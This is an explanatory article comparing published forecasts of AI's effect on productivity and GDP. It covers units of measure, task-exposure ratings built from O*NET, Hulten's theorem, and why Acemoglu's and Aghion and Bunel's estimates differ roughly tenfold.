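# Forecasting AI's effect on productivity: industry-by-industry estimates compared with trend extrapolation

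## The two methods and the units they forecast in

Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity estimate how much more an economy will produce because people and firms use artificial intelligence. Economists, banks, international organisations and AI research groups have published more than a dozen since early 2023. Their estimates of extra annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). For comparison, US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, has grown by about 3% a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. An extra 0.1% a year would be very hard to detect in the statistics, while an extra 30% would double the economy in under three years.

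Most forecasts of AI's effect on productivity use one of two methods. A bottom-up forecast starts from the tasks or industries that AI affects and adds up the effects across the whole economy. Trend extrapolation extends a measured series, such as the computing power behind AI models, and derives the economic effect from it. Low forecasts mostly come from the bottom-up method and high ones from trend extrapolation. But some of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing numbers in different units, which can be fixed with definitions and some arithmetic.

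### Tasks, industries and three measures of output

A task is a type of work, such as reviewing a contract. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) distinguish a task from its instances, which in this case are individual contract reviews. AI spreads one instance at a time, so lawyers can do half their contract reviews with AI and half without. An occupation is a bundle of tasks. An industry is a group of employers that produce similar things, and it usually includes many occupations. A hospital, for example, employs nurses, accountants and cleaners. Most bottom-up forecasts take their tasks from O*NET, a US database of what people do in over 900 occupations.

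GDP growth is the yearly rise in GDP after inflation. Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labor and capital combined, where capital means buildings, machines, computers and software. Nobody can observe TFP directly. Statisticians take the growth of output and subtract the part that extra hours and extra capital account for:

TFP growth ≈ output growth − (labor's share of income × growth in hours) − (capital's share of income × growth in capital)

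Suppose 60% of a country's income goes to workers and 40% to the owners of capital, and AI lets the same people with the same equipment produce 3% more. If nothing else changes, GDP, output per hour and total factor productivity (TFP) all rise by 3%. But suppose firms also find it worthwhile to give each worker more equipment and expand their capital by 5%, which adds about 2% to output (0.4 × 5%). Workers take some of the gain as time off and cut their hours by 2%, which lowers output by about 1.2% (0.6 × 2%). GDP then ends up about 3.8% higher and output per hour almost 6% higher, while TFP is still up by 3%. The effect of AI in this country could therefore be reported as 3%, 3.8% or almost 6%, depending on the measure.

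In published forecasts, labor productivity growth usually differs from total factor productivity (TFP) growth because it includes the effect of growth in capital per worker, which economists call capital deepening. If capital eventually grows in line with output, the gain in labor productivity equals the TFP gain divided by labor's share of income. For a labor share between 60% and two-thirds, that makes it 1.5 to 1.7 times as large as the TFP gain. The OECD, a research and policy organisation of mostly rich countries, has published one forecast in both units. *Miracle or Myth* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labor productivity growth, which is about the ratio the rule implies.

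The gap between productivity and GDP forecasts can be wider. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) is the source of the best-known low forecast, which MIT summarises as a productivity gain of roughly 0.05% a year and a GDP gain of 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years. Per year, the GDP gain is two to three times the productivity gain.

### A higher level or faster growth

An invention can permanently raise an economy's output per hour without permanently raising its growth rate. Economists call this a level effect. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example. Productivity growth rose while light bulbs spread and fell back once everyone had them, but output per hour stayed higher. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate itself, which could happen if AI keeps speeding up the discovery of new ideas.

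While adoption is under way, a level effect looks like a growth effect, since gains that take ten years to arrive show up as ten years of faster growth. Arnon (2025) forecasts the whole path in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a policy research group at the University of Pennsylvania. AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and 0.18 in 2030. Its contribution peaks at about 0.2 points in 2032, then shrinks to a little less than 0.04 points in the long run. The level of TFP is 1.5% higher than without AI by 2035, nearly 3% higher by 2055 and 3.7% higher by 2075. This is almost entirely a level effect, though the forecast up to 2032 shows growth speeding up.

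Over long horizons, whether AI raises productivity once or permanently raises its growth rate matters more than the size of the initial number. For about thirty years, a one-time gain of 3% raises productivity more than a permanent extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth. After fifty years, the faster growth has added about 5%, and the gain continues to increase.

To turn a total gain into a yearly rate, use

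yearly rate = (1 + total gain)^(1/years) − 1

A 7% gain over ten years is 1.07^(1/10) − 1, or about 0.7% a year. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows at 2^(1/15) − 1, or 4.7% a year. Dividing the total gain by the number of years gives about the same rate for the 7% gain (7 ÷ 10 = 0.7) but overstates the rate for the doubling (100 ÷ 15 = 6.7) because it ignores compounding. The 4.7% is the economy's total growth, so if the economy would have grown by 2% a year without AI, AI has added 2.7 percentage points a year.

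One forecast can also combine level and growth effects. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), a compilation of 14 forecasts, includes one by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek that combines baseline growth of 33% over twenty years, a one-time 18% gain from AI and a permanent extra percentage point of annual growth. Multiplying these effects gives 1.33 × 1.18 × 1.22, or about 1.9, which they describe as a "near doubling" of output.

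The investment bank Goldman Sachs published an early and much-quoted forecast, *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, 2023). It estimates that AI could "increase annual global GDP by 7%", which means that a year's GDP would eventually be 7% larger, not that GDP would grow by 7% every year. The paper also estimates that AI would add 1.4 percentage points a year to global productivity growth for ten years. That compounds to about 15%, and a later page from the bank gives a long-run figure of up to 15%. Starting from the 7% headline therefore gives half the yearly effect of starting from the productivity estimate.

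Percent and percentage points are just as easy to confuse. Korinek and colleagues group a Penn Wharton estimate with forecasts of roughly 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year. Arnon's figure is 1.5% in total by 2035, about a tenth as much. Korinek and colleagues cite a Penn Wharton paper by Arnon and Smetters, which may carry a different number, so the discrepancy is worth checking before using either figure.

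### How each method works

A bottom-up forecast goes roughly like this:

1. Break work into tasks and rate which ones AI could speed up substantially. The share that qualifies is the task exposure.
2. Weight the tasks by wages or by the size of each industry, to get the exposed share of the economy.
3. Estimate the diffusion share, the fraction of exposed work that people will actually do with AI by the end date.
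4. Take the cost saving per task from studies of workers who use AI tools.
5. Multiply exposure, diffusion and saving, add up across industries, and convert the total to a yearly rate. A forecast of labor productivity or GDP also needs an allowance for capital deepening.

If 30% of work is exposed to AI, people use AI for half of it, and the saving on that half is 20%, the productivity gain is 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 3%. Over ten years, that is about 0.3 percentage points a year. The G7 forecast in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the same three factors, with separate exposure figures for each industry and separate adoption paths for each country.

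Trend extrapolation goes from the technology to the economy:

1. Pick a series with a long enough record, often training compute, the number of calculations that go into training an AI model.
2. Extend it to the forecast date, with whatever limits on money, chips or energy seem reasonable.
3. Choose a rule that converts computing power into the share of human tasks AI can perform.
4. Put that share into a growth model, a set of equations for how labor, capital and technology produce output, and calculate GDP.
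5. If the model has feedback, put part of the extra output into more AI investment and go round again.

The research institute Epoch AI built its GATE model around this loop. *GATE* (2025) describes three linked modules that turn investment into computing power, computing power into automated tasks, and automated tasks into output, some of which goes back into investment. Not every trend extrapolation includes all these steps. The simplest kind assumes AI will bring a productivity boom similar to the one that followed an earlier technology.

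In practice, many forecasts mix the methods. GATE includes tasks. Arnon counts tasks but bases the pace of adoption on the history of personal computers, the internet and cloud computing. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) mixes the methods most, with two separate estimates. The first is based on earlier technologies. Labor productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 3.1% a year in Europe with electricity, and from 1.4% to 2.2% in the United States with information technology, so Aghion and Bunel expect AI to add 0.8 to 1.3 points. The second estimate multiplies task exposure by savings, as bottom-up forecasts do, and gives 0.68 points of TFP growth. It also relies on a trend, because they assume that computing costs fall 22% a year, which raises the share of exposed tasks where using AI is profitable from 23% to about 50% within ten years.

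Bottom-up forecasts and trend extrapolation differ in where the main number comes from. A forecast is bottom-up if a count of affected work determines the size of the result, even when a historical curve determines its timing.

Some forecasters survey people instead of using either method. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports a survey of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in each group expected US GDP growth of 2.5% a year, compared with standard baselines of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. If AI accounts for the whole difference, its expected contribution is 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points a year.

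### The forecasts side by side

The table starts from Cunningham's compilation, with corrections and additions from the original publications. The last column converts everything to percentage points of extra growth a year. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model what happens if AI comes to perform every task humans can. The table's 18% growth rate is Cunningham's figure for their scenario of full automation within twenty years. The newest OECD-linked estimate, from Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, covers 65 US industries.

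| Forecast | Main number from | Measure | Place and horizon | Published result | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, April 2024 draft | Bottom-up | TFP | US, 10 years | At most 0.71% in total | 0.07 |
| Arnon, Penn Wharton, 2025 | Bottom-up | TFP and GDP | US, to 2035 | 1.5% in total | 0.15 |
| OECD, *Miracle or Myth*, 2024 | Bottom-up | TFP | US, 10 years | 0.25–0.6 points a year | 0.25–0.6 |
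| OECD, Filippucci and colleagues, 2025 | Bottom-up | Labor productivity | US and UK, 10 years | 0.4–1.3 points a year | 0.4–1.3 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2026 | Bottom-up | TFP | US, 10 years | Up to 0.9 points a year | Up to 0.9 |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024, task formula | Bottom-up | TFP | Developed countries, 10 years | 0.68 points a year (range 0.07–1.24) | 0.68 |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024, historical parallel | Trend extrapolation | Labor productivity | Past booms in Europe and US, 10 years | 0.8–1.3 points a year | 0.8–1.3 |
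| Goldman Sachs, Hatzius and colleagues, 2023 | Bottom-up | Labor productivity | US, 10 years after wide adoption | Just under 1.5 points a year (range 0.3–3.0) | 1.5 |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | Trend extrapolation | Output | Advanced economy, full automation in 20 years | Growth of 18% a year | About 16 |
| Epoch AI, *GATE*, 2025 | Trend extrapolation | World GDP | World, by 2035 | Growth of 30% a year | About 27 |

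The figures in the last column can't be read as a ranking because some measure TFP and others measure labor productivity. The OECD's range seems to double from 0.25–0.6 in 2024 to 0.4–1.3 in 2025 partly because the earlier row is TFP and the later one is labor productivity. In labor productivity, the 2024 range was 0.4–0.9, so only the top of the range moved much. Cunningham's own entry for Aghion and Bunel, 0.68 to 1.3, combines both measures in one range. The low end is TFP from the task formula, and the high end is labor productivity from the parallel with electricity.

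The last two rows required subtracting normal growth, because Cunningham lists 18% and 30% as "excess growth" when both are total growth rates. Korinek and Suh's 18% is roughly ten times normal growth, which leaves about 16 points for AI. GATE's 30% leaves about 27 points after subtracting the world's usual 3%. GATE also covers the whole world, while most of the other rows cover the United States. AI Frontiers applied all the rates to US GDP to get its quadrillion-dollar gap, which is fine for a chart, but GATE's rate is still a forecast for the world.

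The forecasts also cover different periods. Misch and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund, whose forecast for Europe is also in Cunningham's list, expect about 1% in total over five years. Per year, that is nearly three times as big as Acemoglu's 0.71% over ten years. Goldman Sachs' ten years begin only once about half of businesses have adopted AI. Growth in the final year can also be far above the average. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP is 32% higher by 2030, which is about 7% a year if spread over four years, but growth in 2030 reaches 15%.

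Adding the last column to an ordinary GDP forecast is also unsafe. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* keeps the 1.5-point productivity estimate but forecasts that AI will add only 0.4 points to US GDP growth by 2034. The bank's economists explain that their existing forecasts already include some technological progress, so adding the full 1.5 points would count part of it twice, and that underlying productivity growth has been slowing. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes the US government's budget projections, already includes AI in its baseline as 0.1 points a year of extra TFP growth over the next decade, according to Third Way's *How will AI impact the federal budget*.

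Finally, some of the published numbers are not predictions. Korinek and Suh's 18% is the outcome of a scenario. GATE's 30% comes from the model's default settings, and its lead author, Ege Erdil, has written that he does not expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. The compilation also includes 2.5 points from the Bank for International Settlements, whose economists assumed 1.5 points of extra productivity growth and worked out the consequences. They took the 1.5 partly from Goldman Sachs, so averaging the Bank's figure with Goldman Sachs's counts Goldman Sachs twice.

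## Rating which tasks AI can affect

Each entry in O*NET, the US Department of Labor database used in most bottom-up forecasts, pairs an occupation with one task. For example, online merchants email customers to confirm their orders, and acute care nurses set up ventilators and catheters. The version used for the best-known AI ratings has 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations and marks each task as core or supplemental. O*NET doesn't include whether AI can do a task, so researchers have to rate that themselves.

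### The 2023 ratings

The most widely used ratings come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They call a task exposed if a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time it takes at equal quality. Equal quality means that whoever receives the work wouldn't notice or care that AI had helped. Every task gets one of four grades:

- E0: the model can't halve the time, or it would make the result worse.
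- E1: a worker with nothing more than ChatGPT could halve the time. This is direct exposure.
- E2: the model alone isn't enough, but developers could plausibly build software on top of it that would halve the time.
- E3: the worker would also need a system that can read and create images. Eloundou and colleagues merge this grade with E2 in their results.

The instructions for raters included worked examples. Repairing faulty equipment is E0 because more than half the work is manual. Negotiating a contract is E2 because each side could write down its position for a model to reconcile, but many people would first have to adopt new tools.

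Human raters and an early version of GPT-4 applied the grades, with GPT-4 rating every task. The human raters were the researchers themselves and annotators who had previously reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. Eloundou and colleagues admit that these raters came from a narrow range of occupations and mostly rated general activities without knowing which job they belonged to. A rating made this way can be wrong for some jobs. For example, casino cashiers and online merchants both execute financial transactions, but the cashiers do it in person.

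Humans and GPT-4 agreed on direct exposure (E1) for 81% of tasks, compared with about 75% expected by chance if two raters each put a random 15% of tasks in E1, roughly the share that both humans and GPT-4 put there.

### From task grades to an occupation's score

Eloundou and colleagues turn the grades into three scores. Alpha is the share of tasks graded E1. Zeta is the share graded E1 or E2. Beta, the one most people quote, counts E1 in full and E2 at half:

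beta = share of E1 + 0.5 × share of E2

Core tasks count twice as much as supplemental ones. Here is the calculation for an invented insurance claims clerk:

| Task | Weight | Grade | Value in beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters to claimants | 2 | E1 | 1 |
| Check claims against company records | 2 | E2 | 0.5 |
| Interview claimants in person | 2 | E0 | 0 |
| Summarize policy documents | 1 | E1 | 1 |
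| File paper forms | 1 | E0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 8, so beta is (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) ÷ 8 = 0.5. Alpha is 3 ÷ 8, or 0.38, and zeta is 5 ÷ 8, or 0.63.

Beta depends on how tasks are weighted as well as how they are graded. Suppose the clerk spends half the day on interviews, 20% on letters, 20% on checking records and 5% on each of the other two tasks. Weighted by time, beta falls to 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.35. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that barbers rate as fairly exposed if tasks aren't weighted by importance, presumably because cutting hair is only one of the tasks listed for the job.

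Across all occupations, the human ratings average 0.14 for alpha, 0.30 for beta and 0.46 for zeta. GPT-4's ratings average 0.14, 0.34 and 0.55. Using zeta instead of alpha therefore makes the average three to four times as high, a far larger change than switching from human raters to GPT-4.

### From occupations to industries

An industry's score is the average over the people it employs. For a productivity forecast, the weights should be wages, because an hour saved is worth more when the worker is paid more:

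industry exposure = sum of (workers × average pay × exposure) ÷ sum of (workers × average pay)

The example below uses exposure figures from Hatzius and colleagues at Goldman Sachs. The staffing and pay are invented.

| Occupation group | Exposure | Construction, per 100 workers | Software, per 100 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building trades | 6% | 75 at $50,000 | None |
| Computer and mathematical | 29% | None | 70 at $130,000 |
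| Management | 32% | 15 at $110,000 | 20 at $170,000 |
| Office support | 46% | 10 at $45,000 | 10 at $50,000 |

Construction has an exposure score of 14% and software 31% when occupations are weighted by headcount. Weighting by wages raises construction to 16%, because its managers are better paid and more exposed than its builders, and lowers software to 30%. Computer workers are almost five times as exposed as builders, but the software industry is only about twice as exposed as construction, because construction firms also employ office workers.

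Goldman Sachs labels its chart as exposure by industry, but the bars show occupation groups, so it's easy to skip this step by accident. A forecaster who used the 6% bar for the construction industry would leave out the industry's office workers.

Weighting jobs by wages instead of employment usually raises a country's measured exposure to AI. In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) calculate that white-collar workers hold 61% of US jobs but earn 74% of wages. The industry rankings in *GPTs are GPTs* use employment weights, so they need reweighting by wages before use in a productivity forecast.

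### Feasibility, difficulty and actual use

Hatzius and colleagues used activity type and difficulty instead of the halving rule. They judged that AI could do 13 of 39 broad work activities from O*NET, up to a difficulty of 4 on O*NET's seven-point scale. They set exposure to zero for jobs that are mainly outdoors or physical, and estimated that 25% of US work is exposed to AI. The estimate ranges from 14% to 27% depending on the difficulty cut-off, and rises to 35% if AI can work with robots.

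Matuschak notes in *Will generative AI cause catastrophic economic dislocation?* that for the activity "getting information", level 2 means following a blueprint, level 4 reviewing a budget and level 6 studying international tax law. Market research analysts need this activity at level 5.35, so on his reading the cut-off excludes the whole activity for them, including the easy lookups that surely make up much of the work. That would explain some odd results, such as computer and mathematical occupations scoring 29%, about the same as farming, fishing and forestry at 28%.

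A third approach measures what people already do with AI. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a measure called observed exposure. A task counts if it is above E0 in the 2023 ratings and appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Tasks that people hand over completely get full weight, and tasks Claude only assists with get half. The task scores are then averaged, weighted by working time.

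Suppose claims clerks have Claude write half of their letters on its own and help with the other half. They also use it for summaries, but only for help, and nobody uses it to check records. Letters then score 0.75 and summaries 0.5, so the clerks' observed exposure is 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.18, which is half the time-weighted beta of 0.35.

| Measure | Overall | Computer and mathematical occupations | Manual work |
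|---|---|---|---|
| Rated feasibility | 30–34% (beta), 46–55% (zeta) | 94% | 0% for stonemasons and cement masons |
| Difficulty cut-off | 25% | 29% | 6% for building trades |
| Observed exposure | 14% | 33% | 1% for all non-cognitive occupations |

The 14% and 1% come from Korinek and colleagues, who separately average observed exposure across cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and get 22%. The figures are low partly because the measure counts assistive use as half and tasks with little recorded use as zero, and because the data are from late 2025. The measure also excludes use of other companies' AI, which probably matters in law, where many firms buy specialized tools.

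But most of the gap between 94% and 33% in computer work probably reflects a real difference between what AI could do and what people use it for. People haven't yet started using AI for many of these tasks, or are held back by legal limits, missing software or the need for a person to check the result. For instance, the 2023 raters marked authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic has never seen anyone use Claude for it.

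For a ten-year forecast, observed exposure is a better starting point than an end point. Korinek and colleagues start with observed exposure of 14% in mid-2026 and assume it reaches 20%, 30% or 50% by 2030, with the top figure near the high end of rated feasibility. Multiplying observed exposure by a diffusion share estimated for all feasible tasks would count slow adoption twice, because observed exposure already excludes tasks that nobody does with AI.

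### How much to count software that doesn't exist yet

The half weight that beta gives E2 is an assumption with a large effect. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) count the US workers whose occupations score above 0.5. Using the 2023 ratings, they get 5.5 million workers if E2 has zero weight, 36 million at half weight and 74 million at full weight. They argue that no data can settle which weight is right.

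That's true if the question is who is exposed today, but a forecast's end date narrows the choice of weight. Ten years is plenty of time to build software that reads a company's records, so a weight close to 1 seems reasonable for a ten-year forecast. The diffusion share can then account for slow adoption. For a two-year forecast, the weight should be much lower.

The extra software that E2 tasks need also costs money. National accounts treat software as capital, so Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, interpret this extra software as capital deepening. If so, some of the gain on E2 tasks belongs in labor productivity but not in TFP. Forecasters who start from the same ratings also use different exposed shares. By their account, Acemoglu uses 20% and the OECD uses 35%.

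### Ratings from 2023 in forecasts made today

The 2023 raters were told to assume a model that could take in about 2,000 words and had no information about the past year. They therefore rated summarizing a longer document or looking up a recent fact online as E2, meaning the task would require future software. Ordinary chatbots now do both. AI agents, which use software tools to carry out work in many steps, often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

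The old ratings are still in use. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of AI exposure and working conditions, combines them with the August 2026 release of O*NET. Observed exposure also uses them, so a task that GPT-4 graded E0 in 2023 scores zero however often people now use Claude for it. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs economists thought AI could automate 25% of work hours, the same share as in Goldman's March 2023 estimate.

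Several researchers have redone the ratings. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025, updated November 2026), Dominski, Boes and Lee had three language models rate the same tasks for four stages of AI: machine learning before ChatGPT, chatbots, reasoning models and agents. Each score, from 0 to 100, averages how much time AI could save, how much of the task it could finish without a person, and how much of the task leaves people with no advantage over AI. The average occupation scores 12, 27, 36 and 45 at the four stages. The share of tasks scoring at least 50 rises from 8% with chatbots to 41% with agents. Computer programmers' score rises by 65 points from the first stage to the last, while roofers' rises by fewer than 10.

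A score of 45 can't directly replace a beta of 0.34 because the two measure different things. The increase from 27 to 45 is more useful, since it suggests that ratings made for chatbots miss a lot of what agents can do. But the three models differ most on this increase, so its size is uncertain.

Mouchel and colleagues kept the halving rule and the four grades, updated the instructions to describe a 2026 agent, and used seven newer models as raters. Exposure went up or down depending on what else the models had to work with:

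| Ratings | Average task score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 0.35 |
| Newer models, no extra material | 0.47 |
| Newer models with news, research and job information, told to grade by the slowest part of the task | 0.31 |
| The same, with each model weighted to match use of Claude | 0.26 |

Averaged by occupation, the last two scores are 0.297 and 0.245, compared with 0.345 in 2023. The 0.245 average is the least convincing, because more than 90% of tasks show no recorded use of Claude, so matching the data favors whichever model gives the lowest ratings. The resulting scores put 24% of the tasks that people do use Claude for in E0. Some of those ratings may be correct, since people can use AI for a task without halving its time, but 24% is a lot of misses for a measure of what AI can do. A range of 0.31 to 0.47, or from about a tenth below the 2023 average to a third above it, looks more defensible.

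Ratings for individual occupations changed much more than the average rating. In the version matched to Claude use, paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89, while court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21. The old ratings might still produce a reasonably good national forecast, but probably not a good forecast for legal services.

The newer ratings may also be wrong. In an earlier paper, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) changed only the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and more than 20% of the grades changed. When the model had news articles and research to draw on, fewer than 2% changed. This shows that the grades are more stable with evidence, but not that they are correct.

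Re-rating tasks also can't capture progress beyond the halving rule's threshold. A task that took half as long with AI in 2023 and that AI completes alone in 2026 is rated E1 both times. The forecast can account for that progress only through the cost saving per task, so a forecaster who updates the exposure ratings but keeps savings estimates from 2023 will miss it.

### Exposed work is not automated work

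Exposure measures how much work AI could affect, though people often read "25% of work is exposed" as "AI will do 25% of work". If AI halves the time a task takes, a worker still has to do the rest, and may use the time saved to get more done. Goldman Sachs expects wide adoption of AI to displace 6–7% of US workers, about a quarter of the share it rates as exposed. Dominski and colleagues found that occupations whose exposure rose more between early 2023 and early 2026 did not lose employment overall, although they did employ fewer people under 30. A productivity forecast that treats the exposed share as the gain makes the same mistake. If 25% of work is exposed and AI saves half the time on all of it, the saving is 12.5% of working time, before any allowance for slow adoption.

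Averaging the grades also treats tasks as separable, as if speeding up one had no effect on the rest. Eloundou and colleagues concede that if jobs don't really break down into tasks, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". Even a single O*NET task can have several parts. Preparing a tax return includes collecting the client's documents, calculating the tax, checking the result, talking to the client and authorizing the return. Dominski and colleagues split each task into about five parts and rate them separately, which gives higher scores than rating whole tasks, but they still average the parts. If AI calculates the tax in seconds but the client takes three weeks to find the receipts, the preparer saves some working time but finishes the return hardly any sooner.

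## Multiplying task savings up to the whole economy

Bottom-up forecasts turn savings on individual tasks into a national figure by weighting each saving by how much the economy spends on the task. The justification is Hulten's theorem, published in 1978. Acemoglu, Arnon, and Aghion and Bunel all use a formula based on it. Their results differ by up to a factor of ten because they put different numbers into the formula.

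### Hulten's theorem

Hulten's theorem is the result that a small cost saving on one task raises total factor productivity (TFP) by the saving times the task's share of total spending. For many tasks at once:

TFP gain ≈ sum of (task's share of spending × cost saving on the task)

Suppose a country spends $5 of every $100 on contract reviews, and AI makes each review 10% cheaper. If everyone keeps working as before, the same output costs $99.50, a saving of 0.5%. Firms usually respond to a lower price, though, and might order 3% more reviews and spend less on something else. The formula can leave this out because firms were already producing at the lowest cost they could, so moving a dollar from one task to another gains almost nothing. The switch to more reviews saves about 0.5 × 10% × 3% × $5, which is less than one cent, compared with 50 cents from the price cut.

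The general proof works the same way. Let C be the lowest possible cost of one unit of output, cᵢ the cost of performing task i once, and xᵢ the number of times firms perform it. If cᵢ changes slightly, C changes by xᵢ times as much, since firms gain nothing by adjusting the mix. Dividing by C gives

% change in C = sum of (cᵢxᵢ ÷ C) × (% change in cᵢ)

and cᵢxᵢ ÷ C is the task's share of spending. If wages and the price of capital stay the same, a 0.5% fall in the cost of output means that the same labor and capital can produce about 0.5% more.

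This formula only works in an efficient economy, where prices match costs and people and equipment are already used where they add the most value. If a monopoly charges far more than its costs, for example, moving workers into that industry raises total output by itself, and the formula misses that gain.

Simple multiplication is also accurate only when the changes are small. If contract reviews become 80% cheaper and firms order no more of them, the cost of the country's output falls by 4%. If firms keep spending the same share of their money on reviews, and so get about five times as many, it falls by almost 8%. This makes little difference to the totals in most bottom-up forecasts. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, compares simple multiplication with the full model that Korinek and colleagues use for their scenarios. Multiplication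 gives total gains of 0.7%, 3.2% and 14.4%, and the full model gives 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4%.

The formula has bigger gaps. A product or kind of work that doesn't exist yet has no share of spending, so it adds nothing to the sum, however valuable it turns out to be. Cheaper research does count, but only as a saving on research budgets. If 3% of spending goes to research and AI makes research 20% cheaper, the formula adds 0.6%. It leaves out the extra discoveries, which could raise productivity in every industry.

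### Acemoglu's 0.66%

Acemoglu splits the two terms of the formula into four:

TFP gain = exposed share × share where AI pays × labor cost saving × labor's share of costs

His calculation goes like this:

1. AI could affect 20% of US work, weighted by its value.
2. Using AI will be profitable for 23% of that work within ten years. So AI affects 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of the economy.
3. On that work, AI saves 27% of labor costs.
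4. Labor makes up 53.5% of the cost of exposed tasks, and the rest is capital. So the total cost falls by 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4%.
5. The TFP gain is 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% over ten years, or a little under 0.07 percentage points a year.

The 20% comes from the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. The 23% is a 2024 estimate by Svanberg and colleagues of the share of computer vision tasks, such as inspecting products by camera, that US firms could profitably hand over to AI at current costs. The 27% is the average of a 40% saving in a writing experiment and a 14% gain in customer service.

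The April 2024 draft gives 0.71% instead of 0.66%, apparently because it uses a different labor share. Aghion and Bunel, who worked from the draft, give Acemoglu's labor share as 57%, and 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 is 0.71%.

In an article for Fortune (2024), Acemoglu gives a shorter version, multiplying 4.6% of tasks by an average gain of "about 14%". That 14% already includes the labor share, so multiplying by the labor share again would count it twice. The figure also matches the customer service result, which makes it easy to mistake for a saving in labor time.

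Acemoglu thinks even 0.71% is probably too high, because most trials of AI tools involve easy-to-learn tasks. These have a clear measure of success, so a model can learn from examples what good work looks like. In hard-to-learn tasks, the right decision depends on a lot of context, and there is no objective record of who got it right. In the Fortune article, he gives the example of medicine, where AI could help doctors with diagnosis and prescriptions, but only if models become much more reliable. Allowing for smaller savings on hard tasks reduces the draft's estimate from 0.71% to less than 0.55%. If AI saves a quarter as much on hard tasks as on easy ones, that reduction implies that about 30% of the affected work is hard.

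Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks is sensible, but it lowers his estimate by only about a quarter. The same cut would lower a 6.8% forecast to 5.3%. Most of the gap between his forecast and more optimistic ones comes from his other inputs.

### The same formula with larger inputs

Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI (20%), the share of those tasks that can be profitably automated within ten years (23%), the labor cost savings on them (27%) and labor's share of costs (53.5%), which gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over ten years. Aghion and Bunel replace these figures with 60%, 50%, 40% and 57%. Their result is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 6.8% over ten years, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

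Exposure and the profitable share account for most of the difference. Raising exposure from 20% to 60% triples the result, and raising the profitable share from 23% to 50% more than doubles it again. The higher cost saving raises the result by about half, and the labor share adds less than a tenth. Far more trials have measured the cost saving than the other inputs, but another trial of AI writing tools wouldn't do much to settle the disagreement.

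The 60% is the least convincing input. It comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), who rated the abilities each occupation requires rather than its tasks. They divided occupations into high and low exposure, and every worker in a high-exposure occupation counts as fully exposed. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge the figure isn't a share of GDP, but assume the two are similar. They also cite task-based estimates of 18.5% and 19.9%, so their choice of method triples the exposed share.

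The case for 50% is better because that figure allows for falling computing costs. By using 23%, Acemoglu assumes that AI will be no cheaper to use in ten years than it was at the start. Both figures come from Svanberg and colleagues. Aghion and Bunel take the rate at which costs fall from a study of computing prices. If costs halved every year instead, the profitable share would reach about 80%. All these figures are for computer vision, so none is direct evidence about language models.

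The 40% saving is an average of three studies. Acemoglu left out the one with the largest effect, a programming experiment with a saving of 56%, because he considered its task too narrow. Aghion and Bunel include it, and they count the customer service gain as about 25%, the level it reached after a few months, while Acemoglu uses 14%. Using 25% seems reasonable for a ten-year forecast, since workers get better with a tool. Aghion and Bunel keep Acemoglu's labor share because they found no better estimate.

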